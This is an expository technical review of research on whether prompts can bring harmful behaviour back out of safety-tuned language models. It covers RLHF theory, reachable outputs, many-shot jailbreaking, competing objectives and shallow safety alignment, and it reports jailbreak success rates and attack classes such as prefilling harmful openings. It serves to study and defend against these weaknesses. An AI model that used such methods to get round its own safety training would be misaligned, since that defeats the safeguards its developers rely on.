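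A model can have a small average error but a large error on the prompts that matter for elicitation. Suppose a model differs from an exact mixture by 0.02 bits per sentence on average, and text from P₋ makes up one millionth of the total. The average difference on text from P₋ could then be as large as 20,000 bits per sentence. Tests on coin flips are therefore much weaker evidence about jailbreaks than tests that put examples of the behaviour in the prompt, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

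### Models trained on the same data

Wolf and colleagues motivate the mixture by pointing to the sources of a model's training text. Marks and colleagues likewise describe a model's characters as based on real people, fictional characters and other entities in the training data. If models exactly reproduced their sources in proportion to each source's share of the data, two models trained on the same data would have the same components and priors. After identical safety training, the same prompts should then work on both.

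In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested this with 150 one-billion-parameter models. For each of 25 sets of pretraining data, they used three base models that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. Two copies of each base model then went through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

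Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues calculated how often the model did not refuse, and correlated these rates between pairs of models. They corrected for sampling noise, so identical models would have a correlation of 1.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
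| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work depends much more on the individual training run than on the data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model from the same run 67% of the time, compared with 27% for a model from another run on the same data. The pattern of successful jailbreaks was always enough to identify which of the 75 runs a model came from, and 50 randomly selected prompts were enough 98% of the time.

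Models can have different weaknesses even when they share a seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, so only the hardware, software and tiny variations in the computation could differ. Models from these repeated runs had a correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data.

These results are evidence against the idea that components simply mirror sources. Sharing the data raised the correlation by only 0.03, while sharing the run as well raised it by another 0.17. All three correlations are high, however, partly because every model tends to refuse the plainest requests and to comply when the strongest templates are used. On the prompts that combine a template with a request, Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request. The gap in correlation between pairs from the same run and pairs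 that shared only their data then grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

The data had more influence on how often jailbreak prompts succeeded overall, accounting for 49% of the variation between models, although the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70%). In terms of the mixture, the data may partly determine the prior of harmful behaviour, while the individual run may determine which prompts have a high likelihood ratio. This is only a possible interpretation, since the overall success rate of jailbreak prompts does not measure α.

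The mixture theorem can still hold despite these results, because it applies to one model at a time. Each training run could produce a different mixture, with its own components and effective prompts. But then a list of the sources in the training data would not reveal those components. Jailbreaks are often unlike anything in the training text, so the data may do little to determine how a model responds to them. Similarly, some of Xie and colleagues' networks fitted their data equally well but differed in how they used examples.

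Chang and colleagues used only small models from one family, so larger models may be more consistent. Their automatic judge also missed many refusals. It counted 53% of the replies to jailbreaks as non-refusals, but a check of its labels lowered this to about 28%. When two of the researchers labelled replies from four models by hand, pairs of models from the same run still agreed more than pairs that shared only training data. A developer who retrains a model on the same data may therefore need to search for jailbreaks again, because the results from the first run only partly carry over.

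## Can a model's architecture put some outputs beyond every prompt?

Yes, but researchers have proved this only for exact outputs, such as rare tokens in a few models and nearly all strings longer than the prompt. No known limit of this kind covers a whole class of behaviour, such as rude replies. Depending on its weights, a transformer may ignore every prompt, or there may be a prompt for every answer up to a given length. Whether some prompt can produce a given output therefore depends mostly on what the particular model has learned.

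### Reachable outputs

Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies whether a system's inputs can steer it into a desired state. The reachable set contains every state that some input can bring about. Soatto and colleagues distinguish reaching a sentence with some small probability from reaching it almost surely. They call a model controllable only if every meaningful sentence has some starting text that leads to it with a probability close to one. This condition resembles the strong form of the elicitation claim, but it covers only sentences that someone might have posted on the internet.

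Soatto and colleagues' proof of controllability needs a very demanding condition. In a conversation where the user and the model take turns writing one token each, changing one particular token while holding the others fixed must produce every token in the vocabulary exactly once as the model's next token. A model that gives the same next token after two different substitutions fails this condition. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable also depends on a postulate linking the proof to real models. They call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and consider the experiments needed to test it infeasible.

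*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition that is easier to test. The user places a prompt before a fixed text x₀, and the model continues by greedy decoding. An output is reachable from x₀ if some prompt makes the model write exactly that output next. The set Rᵏ(x₀) contains the outputs reachable with prompts of at most k tokens.

For an exact output, this standard is looser than the strong form. Greedy decoding always produces an output whose probability is above 50%, but it also selects a word with a probability of only 2% if every other word is less likely.

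### What one attention head can output

A transformer's attention heads move information between tokens. For each position in the text, a head uses softmax to give every token a weight, then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on how far a prompt can shift this average.

Suppose the fixed text alone would make the head output a certain vector, and the user wants a different one. The part of the original vector perpendicular to the target is useless, so the prompt has to cancel it. If d is the length of that part, the target is unreachable with k prompt tokens whenever

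d > k × exp(s) × σM / g

Here g is the total attention weight of the fixed text before softmax scales the weights to add up to one, and exp(s) is the largest such weight that a prompt token could get. M is the length of the longest prompt embedding. The number σ is the largest singular value of the matrix that produces the values, which is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The exponent s likewise depends on how much the matrices that produce the attention scores can stretch a vector.

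The proof compares the fixed text's share of the attention with the prompt's. If the prompt's total weight is D, the fixed text keeps a share g/(g + D), so its perpendicular part shrinks from d to dg/(g + D). The prompt contributes a vector no longer than σM × D/(g + D), so it can cancel the perpendicular part only if σM × D is at least dg. For a prompt of k tokens, D is at most k × exp(s). With g = 100, exp(s) = 10 and σM = 2, each prompt token can cancel a length of at most 0.2, so a perpendicular part of length 1 needs at least five tokens.

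The right-hand side grows with k, so the theorem sets a minimum prompt length but never permanently excludes a target. It can also be very loose, because exp(s) covers the worst possible alignment between the prompt and the fixed text. If s were 20, exp(s) would be nearly 500 million, and the theorem would exclude almost nothing. However, a weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, and this simpler fact does set a permanent limit.

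Both limits apply to producing an exact vector from a single attention head. A full model has many heads and layers with other operations between them, and many different final vectors produce the same word. Bhargava and colleagues call the multi-layer case an open problem. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) still gives bounds for self-attention as the theoretical upper limits on reachable sets.

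### Experiments with single tokens

Bhargava and colleagues also searched for working prompts on three models from 2023. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and tried to make a chosen token the model's most likely next token by adding at most ten prompt tokens.

| Target token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
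| One of the model's 75 likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The true next token is an easy target because a good model often already ranks it near the top, so the random targets are more informative. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the random targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the length of the prompt it needed. A very low probability therefore does not make a token unreachable.

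The 54% of random targets that the search missed may still be reachable. The search spent about two minutes of computing on each target for the smaller models, and a longer search might have found more. All the percentages are therefore lower bounds on the share of targets that are reachable.

Every target was also a single token. For greedy decoding to produce a whole sentence, one prompt must make each token in the sentence the top choice after the tokens before it. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to later work, so their results do not show that short prompts can produce arbitrary sentences.

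### Reaching a kind of reply

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask instead which properties of a reply are reachable, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat the model as a black box, sample prompts and record the property of each reply. If the property has N possible values, a sample of at least

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

prompts (and no fewer than N) will contain, with confidence 1 − δ, every value that at least a share p of such prompts would produce. For two values, polite and rude, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes 368 prompts.

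The guarantee holds only for prompts like those in the sample. If 368 ordinary letters brought no rude reply, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of ordinary letters would bring one. But we would know nothing about strange letters written to provoke a rude reply, which hardly ever appear in such a sample.

In one experiment, researchers asked three small models from 2025 for stories at a given level of formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. None of the models covered the whole formality scale within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Larger versions of Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, covered more of the scale than smaller ones. Plain requests therefore often fail even for harmless properties, but these failures are weak evidence that every prompt would fail.

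### More answers than prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* points out that there are fewer short prompts than longer answers. Each prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are about Tᵏ prompts of up to k tokens and Tʳ answers of r tokens, so these prompts can make at most about a fraction Tᵏ⁻ʳ of the answers more likely than not. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the answers are one token longer than the longest prompts, that fraction is about one in 50,000. The same limit applies to greedy decoding, because each prompt leads to exactly one output.

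Accepting a lower probability hardly helps. After a given prompt, at most a million answers can each have a probability of one in a million or more. A million choices amount to only about 1.3 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. For most strings of r tokens, a prompt that raises their probability to q therefore needs at least about

r − log(1/q) / log T

tokens, which is nearly as many as the string itself.

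Most of these strings are gibberish, and the argument does not show that any particular sensible text is beyond every prompt. A model may recite a whole famous poem when given only its title, because training has stored the poem in the model's weights. If the model has not stored a text and cannot work it out, the prompt must supply the missing information.

Suppose someone sets a locker to a random ten-digit code after a model's training has ended. The model gives every possible code a positive probability, and for each code there is probably a prompt that makes the model print it, such as a request to repeat those ten digits. But a user who does not know the code cannot tell which of these prompts to send, and any prompt they choose has a one in ten billion chance of producing the right code. So a prompt that produces the right answer can exist without helping the person who needs the answer.

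This reduces the claim's force somewhat. A model that has learned nothing about a dangerous subject still gives a positive probability to a correct, detailed text about it, just as it does to the locker code, but a user who also lacks the knowledge can't get it from the model with any prompt. The argument offers no protection when the model has learned the information or can derive it, or against a class of outputs such as rude replies, for which a single prompt may be enough.

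### Short prompts and long answers

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* also derives a limit from how attention works. Each position divides its attention among all the tokens so far, so the prompt's share shrinks as the answer grows. A ten-token prompt makes up half of the text after ten tokens of answer, but only 0.1% after 10,000. The paper proves that, for a fixed transformer and a long enough answer, a prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the answer's average log probability per token.

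A short prompt can have a decisive effect even when its average effect per sentence is small, so a small average doesn't show that the prompt's influence wears off. In the office with two clerks, the rude one writes one letter in a million. A rude letter of a thousand sentences is about a million times as probable after four rude opening sentences as it was before. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, which comes to only 0.014 for each of the thousand sentences. The prompt established which clerk was writing, but it barely changed the average because the letter's own first few sentences would have revealed the clerk anyway.

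The same bound applies to any text at the start of the model's input, including a developer's system prompt, so the system prompt's direct influence may also fade in a long conversation. The paper also proves that a prompt can be so long that the model gives a particular answer almost the same probability whatever question follows, provided that the questions have the same length and end in the same token. The proofs do not establish that either effect appears within the context window of a real model.

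### Words that can never come first

The output layer can make a word unreachable by greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring word, no matter how long the prompt is. In the simplest design, a word's score is the dot product of its fixed vector and the network's final vector. Suppose the vector for "stupid" lies exactly halfway between the vectors for "kind" and "long". Its score is then always the average of their scores, so no final vector can make it higher than both. For example, if "kind" scores 5 and "long" scores 3, "stupid" scores 4.

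*Stolen Probability* (Demeter et al., 2020) proved the general result that a word cannot be the top choice if its vector lies inside the convex hull of other words' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The word's score is then a weighted average of the other words' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) restates this result.

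The word still has a positive probability, so random sampling can produce it. In the three-word example, its probability can reach one third, when all the scores are equal. In general, such a word's probability can't exceed 50%, because some other word is always at least as probable. These words are counterexamples to the strong form of the elicitation claim, and they result from geometry rather than safety training.

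Such words are rare in practice. If the vectors had only one dimension, only the two words at the ends of the line could ever score highest, but with more dimensions, more words can lie on the outside of the shape. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public language and translation models and found such tokens in 13 of them. These tokens were very infrequent and unlikely to affect the models' quality. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* reports that the same code found none in two more models.

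Even a developer who deliberately placed the token "stupid" inside the hull would gain little, because the model could often spell the word from smaller tokens and could be rude in many other ways.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Ordinary prompts, made of tokens, are called hard prompts. Some researchers instead steer models with soft prompts, which are lists of freely chosen vectors used in place of token embeddings. Prefix-tuning inserts such vectors at every attention layer. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that even soft prompts and prefixes are less powerful than changing a model's weights. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by the same group, proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function.

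In the earlier result, a prefix takes some attention away from the text that follows it, but it takes the same proportion from every token. If a head gives 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, a prefix that absorbs half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 10%, so the ratio is still three to one. The prefix's only other effect is to shift the head's output. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills that a model already has, but cannot teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention.

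That conclusion holds exactly for a single layer that receives the same text vectors with and without the prefix. In a deep network, the prefix changes those vectors before they reach the later layers, so the attention pattern there can change too. The conclusion also doesn't cover how many skills a trained model has available to combine. It therefore doesn't show that a particular harmful behaviour is missing.

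The universality proofs avoid the limit by choosing favourable weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) likewise constructs a special transformer for its proof, and finds limits for weaker ones. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that such constructions do not capture the pretrained models people use. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) says the 2024 proof does not imply that anyone could learn the required prefixes in practice.

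Hsu and Lai (2026) answer the first objection in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* by proving that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. Their construction imitates a standard statistical method, which predicts a value as an average of known examples, with more weight on examples close to the new input. Attention already computes weighted averages, so each prompt vector can represent one example. Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations to find a vector whose attention weight reflects how close the example is to the input and whose value equals the example's answer.

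An untrained layer has no learned information, so the prompt must contain everything the output depends on. As in the locker code example, the user can get any answer by supplying it. The proof shows how much information a soft prompt can contain, but it gives no reason to think that a short request could get the same behaviour from a model that had not learned it.

### Why these proofs do not carry over to text

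A soft-prompt vector can hold far more information than a text token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry 65,536 bits, as many as about 4,200 tokens. Soft-prompt vectors can also have any magnitude. In Hsu and Lai's basic construction, approximating a smooth function on a surface with a tenth of the error takes about 100 times as many vectors, and the bound on each vector's magnitude grows tenfold. Token embeddings have fixed magnitudes, which was also an obstacle in Jiang and Haghtalab's proof.

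*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows the difference in a small experiment. The researchers trained a transformer to predict flips of coins, each with an unknown bias drawn evenly from all possible values. They then looked for a prompt that would make its predictions as accurate as possible for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt achieved this, but an exhaustive search of six-token text prompts found none that did.

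Bayes' rule explains the failure. After three tails in a row, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 20%, but one head would raise that to 33%, because three flips leave the coin's bias uncertain. If the bias were known to be 20% heads, the prediction would stay at 20%. The ideal predictor's estimate would become that stable only after a much longer run of flips.

The researchers also wanted the model to predict optimally when the coin was one of two particular coins. An ideal predictor that starts with an even spread of belief over all biases will have beliefs with a single peak after any run of flips, and no further evidence can split that peak in two. Soft prompts improved the model's predictions but didn't make them optimal either, while some methods that changed the weights did. So even a perfectly Bayesian model can have a pattern of behaviour that no prompt produces, although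 every individual sequence of flips remains possible.

A single finite transformer can still be built to compute any computable function when given the right text prompt, as *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves. It works like a computer that runs the prompt as a program. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* constructs a transformer that can be prompted to give any answer up to a chosen length, using prompts longer than the answers. The paper also mentions the opposite extreme, a transformer that outputs zero scores for every input, so the prompt has no effect.

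A real model lies somewhere between these two, and its architecture alone does not determine where. The developer, at least, can inspect its weights, but the same paper proves that deciding whether any prompt of limited length produces a given answer is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

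## Does safety fine-tuning remove harmful behaviour or only make it rarer?

Safety fine-tuning usually makes harmful behaviour rarer without removing it. Even the ideal solution to the standard RLHF problem leaves some probability on every reply the model could give before training, and real training falls short of that solution. Whether a prompt can bring the behaviour back depends on how training changes the model's response to evidence in the prompt, and experiments differ on this. In one comparison, instruction tuning mainly lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour. In another, training against one kind of prompt almost stopped such prompts from working.

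### The optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty

One formula combines the two aims of RLHF, highly rated replies and closeness to the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of the reply y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger λ keeps the tuned model closer to it. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative for every reply is zero:

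r(y) − λ (log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) − μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ), multiplied by a factor that is the same for every reply. The probabilities add up to one only if this factor is 1/Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all replies. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. Suppose the starting model is polite 90% of the time and rude 10% of the time, and a polite reply earns 3 units more reward than a rude one. With λ = 1, the optimal model is rude 0.55% of the time. Halving λ lowers this to about 0.03%.

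*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so no reply that was possible before tuning becomes impossible. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) likewise describes the result as the starting model with each reply's probability reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

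Korbak and colleagues also describe two cases in which the optimal distribution gives some replies a probability of zero. Without the KL penalty, it puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. Under a strict yes-or-no rule, such as a ban on swearing, it gives zero probability to every reply that breaks the rule and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. A network with a softmax output can approach these solutions but not reach them.

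### What a prompt has to overcome

Suppose that every harmful reply earns the same reward and every safe reply earns Δ more, whatever the prompt. Dividing the formula for harmful replies by the formula for safe ones cancels Z and leaves

odds of harm after tuning = starting odds × exp(−Δ/λ)

If Δ/λ is 23, fine-tuning cuts the odds of a rude reply by a factor of about ten billion. If the starting model answered a request rudely half the time, the fine-tuned model would do so about once in ten billion replies. A prompt would have to raise the starting model's odds of rudeness to ten billion to one to make the fine-tuned model as likely to be rude as polite.

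Whether any prompt can bring out harmful behaviour after tuning depends on the starting model. In the example of the two clerks, the rude clerk writes one letter in a million and makes each sentence rude with probability 90%. Before tuning, even a prompt that leaves no doubt that the rude clerk is writing gives odds of only 9 to 1 that a sentence is rude. After tuning, no prompt can raise the chance of a rude sentence above about one in a billion. The strong form of the elicitation claim is therefore false for the tuned model, although rudeness is still possible. Theorem 1 does not apply, because no component of the tuned model stays ill-behaved.

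If the rude clerk is instead always rude, the odds can rise from their starting value without limit, and each rude sentence in the prompt multiplies them by 100. Before tuning, four rude sentences make the next one rude with probability 99%. After tuning reduces the starting odds ten-billion-fold, the user needs nine, only five more than before.

### Where real training falls short of the optimum

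The formula describes the optimal solution for each prompt separately, but a real training run adjusts one set of weights on a limited sample of prompts. Fan notes that many RLHF algorithms optimise approximations to the objective and may not reach its optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the starting model.

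*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives a way to track whether fine-tuning is bringing a model closer to the optimum. The average reward minus the KL penalty equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence of the tuned model from the optimum, so a rise in this score means the divergence has fallen.

However, rare harmful replies barely affect the score, because this divergence is an average over the replies the tuned model itself produces. Suppose the optimum gives a rude reply a probability of one in a trillion, but the tuned model gives it one in a million. The reply is then a million times more likely than it should be, yet this adds only about 0.000013 to the divergence. Prompts that never appear in training add nothing to it.

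The reward gap also varies between prompts. Korbak and colleagues stress that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that it scores some inputs wrongly. If a strange prompt makes the reward model penalise a rude reply much less, Δ/λ might fall from 23 to 2 for that prompt. At the optimum, rudeness would then be only about seven times less likely, and a user would need far less evidence to overcome the tuning.

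### Changing the starting point

Su and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the survival of harmful answers, which their theorem on jailbreaks assumes. The penalty rewards the tuned model for staying close to the starting model even when the starting model's answers to a request are mostly harmful. Their modified objective, E-RLHF, changes the comparison for harmful requests only. It measures the distance from the starting model's answers to a safer version x′ of the request x, for example the same request with an instruction to follow ethical standards. The optimum becomes

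π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x′) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

If the starting model answers prompt x harmfully half the time but prompt x′ only 1% of the time, the difference lowers the odds of harm by a further factor of 99, but harmful answers remain possible.

Su and colleagues tested a version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. They started from a public model already trained to follow instructions, and measured how often attacks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

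| Model | HarmBench, average success | AdvBench, average success | Helpfulness score (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.47% | 40.09% | 6.3 |
| Standard DPO | 42.00% | 28.40% | 6.8 |
| Modified DPO | 36.95% | 20.89% | 6.6 |

On HarmBench, the modification reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful output three times as much as standard DPO did, and made the model slightly less helpful. More than a third of the attempts still succeeded. Applying the safety instruction to all training prompts made the model less safe than applying it only to the harmful ones. The success rates are averages over ten attack methods and the plain request, so they do not show whether the worst possible prompt became any less effective.

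### The prior and the rate

Training could change the prior α, the rate at which each sentence of the prompt shifts the odds towards the ill-behaved component, or both. If every sentence adds the same log evidence β, then after n sentences

log odds = log [α/(1 − α)] + nβ

Lowering the prior moves the whole line down, while lowering the rate makes it flatter.

| Effect of training | Prior α | Evidence per sentence β | Sentences needed for even odds |
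|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 14 |
| Lower prior | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 28 |
| Lower rate | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 139 |
| Rate of zero | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | No number is enough |
| Lower prior, higher rate | 10⁻³⁰ | 5 | 14 |

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that fine-tuning raised the number of in-context examples needed to produce harmful replies, but enough examples still produced them. A developer who measures only how often a model misbehaves on ordinary requests learns how likely harmful replies are without such examples, but not how quickly they become more likely as examples are added.

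### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure the two quantities separately. They assume that a model holds several tasks in mind and updates their weights after each example in the prompt. With two tasks, the predicted probability of the next example after n examples is

(ρ₁ P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁ P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ P₂^(Kn))

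Here ρ is a task's prior, P is the probability of each example under that task, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The prior sets the starting point, while K and the ratio P₁/P₂ set the rate.

Suppose K is 1, and an unwanted task gives each example a probability of 0.8 while the alternative gives it 0.2. Each example multiplies the odds of the unwanted task by four. From a prior of one in a million, the odds become even after 10 examples, and from one in a trillion, after 20. In both cases the predicted probability eventually levels off at 0.8, so a lower prior delays the behaviour but doesn't reduce how likely it eventually becomes.

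The researchers first trained small GPT-2-style networks, with 8 to 114 million parameters, on synthetic documents from five equally weighted sources. They then trained the networks to favour one source and tried to bring back the others with examples. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample texts, strongly changed the networks' priors over the sources but left most of their knowledge of each source intact. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. DPO damaged that knowledge more and even reduced the probabilities the networks gave to text from the favoured source.

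Arora and colleagues then fitted the formula to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. For each model and each set of questions, they built 50 prompts with as many examples as the context window could hold. The questions covered reasoning, undesirable personas and harmful requests.

Finally, they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. Tuning lowered the prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior weight still approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the priors but not what the model has learned about each task, perhaps because developers use far less computing power for it than for pretraining.

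This is evidence that the tuning did not reach the optimum of RLHF with a large, constant reward gap. That optimum would have lowered the probability of an unsafe reply after every prompt, including prompts full of unsafe examples.

The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. On the seven models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5%, but only on the synthetic data. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. If another curve fits as well, the split between prior and rate partly reflects the choice of formula.

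### Could RLHF raise the rate?

Wolf and colleagues found a hint that safety training might make prompts more effective per sentence. They repeated their Llama 2 experiment on a pretrained model without RLHF. For both behaviours tested, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, the estimated β was about five times smaller than in the RLHF model. This fits their conjecture, which they leave open, that training lowers α while raising β.

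A higher β does not by itself shorten the prompt a user needs. In the last row of the earlier table, β is five times higher, but the prior is so low that the user still needs 14 sentences. To show that RLHF made a behaviour easier to bring out, one would have to show that the required prompt became shorter.

The estimate may also have a simpler explanation. β is the slope of the line Wolf and colleagues fitted to the divergence between the model and its ill-behaved copy. RLHF moves the model further from the copy, so the line starts higher. If both models converge on their copies after a similar number of sentences, the line for the RLHF model must be steeper, even if no sentence has become more persuasive in any useful sense.

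### Training that lowers the rate

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning can reduce the rate too. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were conversations in which an assistant repeatedly insults the user or answers harmful requests, then responds properly to the last message. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

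They measured how the negative log-probability of a bad reply, −log P, changed as the prompt contained more bad examples. On a logarithmic scale, a negative slope means that further examples make the bad reply more likely. For insults, the slope was −0.013 before training and 0.001 afterwards, so extra examples no longer made insults more likely. On two of the three sets of harmful requests, the slope also ended at or above zero. With up to 48 examples in the prompt, training almost eliminated bad replies. The model still learned from harmless examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

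A lower prior alone does not easily explain this, because it would have delayed the effect without flattening the slope. In the example of the two clerks, it is as if a letter full of insults were no longer a sign that the next sentence would be rude. The mixture theorem requires a component that stays ill-behaved on this kind of text, and the model no longer has one.

The protection has limits. On the remaining set of harmful requests, the slope was still −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that bad replies would return at about 256 examples, roughly four times as many as fit in the model's context window. They trained and tested on the same general kind of prompt, so other kinds might still draw out bad replies. Like the models in the other experiments on rates, this one does not write out its reasoning before answering, as a reasoning model would.

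### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains some failures of safety training by competing objectives, without assuming a mixture. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that a refusal would break a harmless instruction or be a very unlikely continuation.

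In the RLHF formula, such a prompt can raise the starting odds of harm by making a refusal implausible, or it can shrink the net reward gap between safe and harmful replies. If a safe reply normally gets 23λ more reward than a harmful one but loses 20λ for ignoring a harmless instruction, the gap falls to 3λ, and tuning makes harm only about 20 times less likely instead of ten billion times.

Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses much more varied text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms that safety training never included, such as another language. It then answers competently but without the caution it learned in safety training.

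Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from 2023. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests based on the developers' own safety tests, and on more than 96% of all the requests tested. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it was on topic, without checking its accuracy. They argue that making models larger will not solve the problem of competing objectives, and may widen the mismatch between a model's abilities and its safety training unless that training covers the new abilities too.

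*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that safety training mainly makes existing refusals more likely and leaves the harmful ability in place. It bases this on evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks redistributes existing skills instead of adding new ones. The inference is plausible, but experiments on reasoning do not establish what safety training does, and Arora and colleagues' work on DPO shows that heavier training can damage what a model has learned.

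### Safety that acts on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, propose that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Training can make a harmful reply extremely rare just by suppressing its opening. If anything then produces that opening, the model continues the reply as it would have before training.

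The researchers compared tuned and untuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on answers to 330 harmful requests. The two versions' predictions differed much more on the first few tokens than on later ones. When the researchers made the untuned models begin their replies with just the first words of a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to as little as 1.0% for Gemma.

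Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People rarely write a reply that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so it gets almost no correction on how to continue from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Under the theorem's conditions, the training signal stays concentrated on early tokens through any fixed number of steps, so later predictions remain close to the base model's.

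The RLHF optimum is not inherently shallow in this way. Suppose a reply has begun rudely, and the odds are a million to one in favour of the starting model continuing rudely. If an apology at this point earned 23λ more reward than further insults, the optimum would lower those odds to about 1 to 10,000, and the reply would almost certainly recover. Shallow safety is therefore a sign that training stopped short of the optimum, unless the reward model scores a reply that recovers no higher than one that stays rude.

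Qi and colleagues tested a remedy by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. They also trained it on ordinary instructions so that it would stay useful.

| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful reply already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
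| Automated prompt search, the researchers' 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated prompt search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model's score on a test of usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped most in the situation it imitated, and much less against prompts found by automated search.

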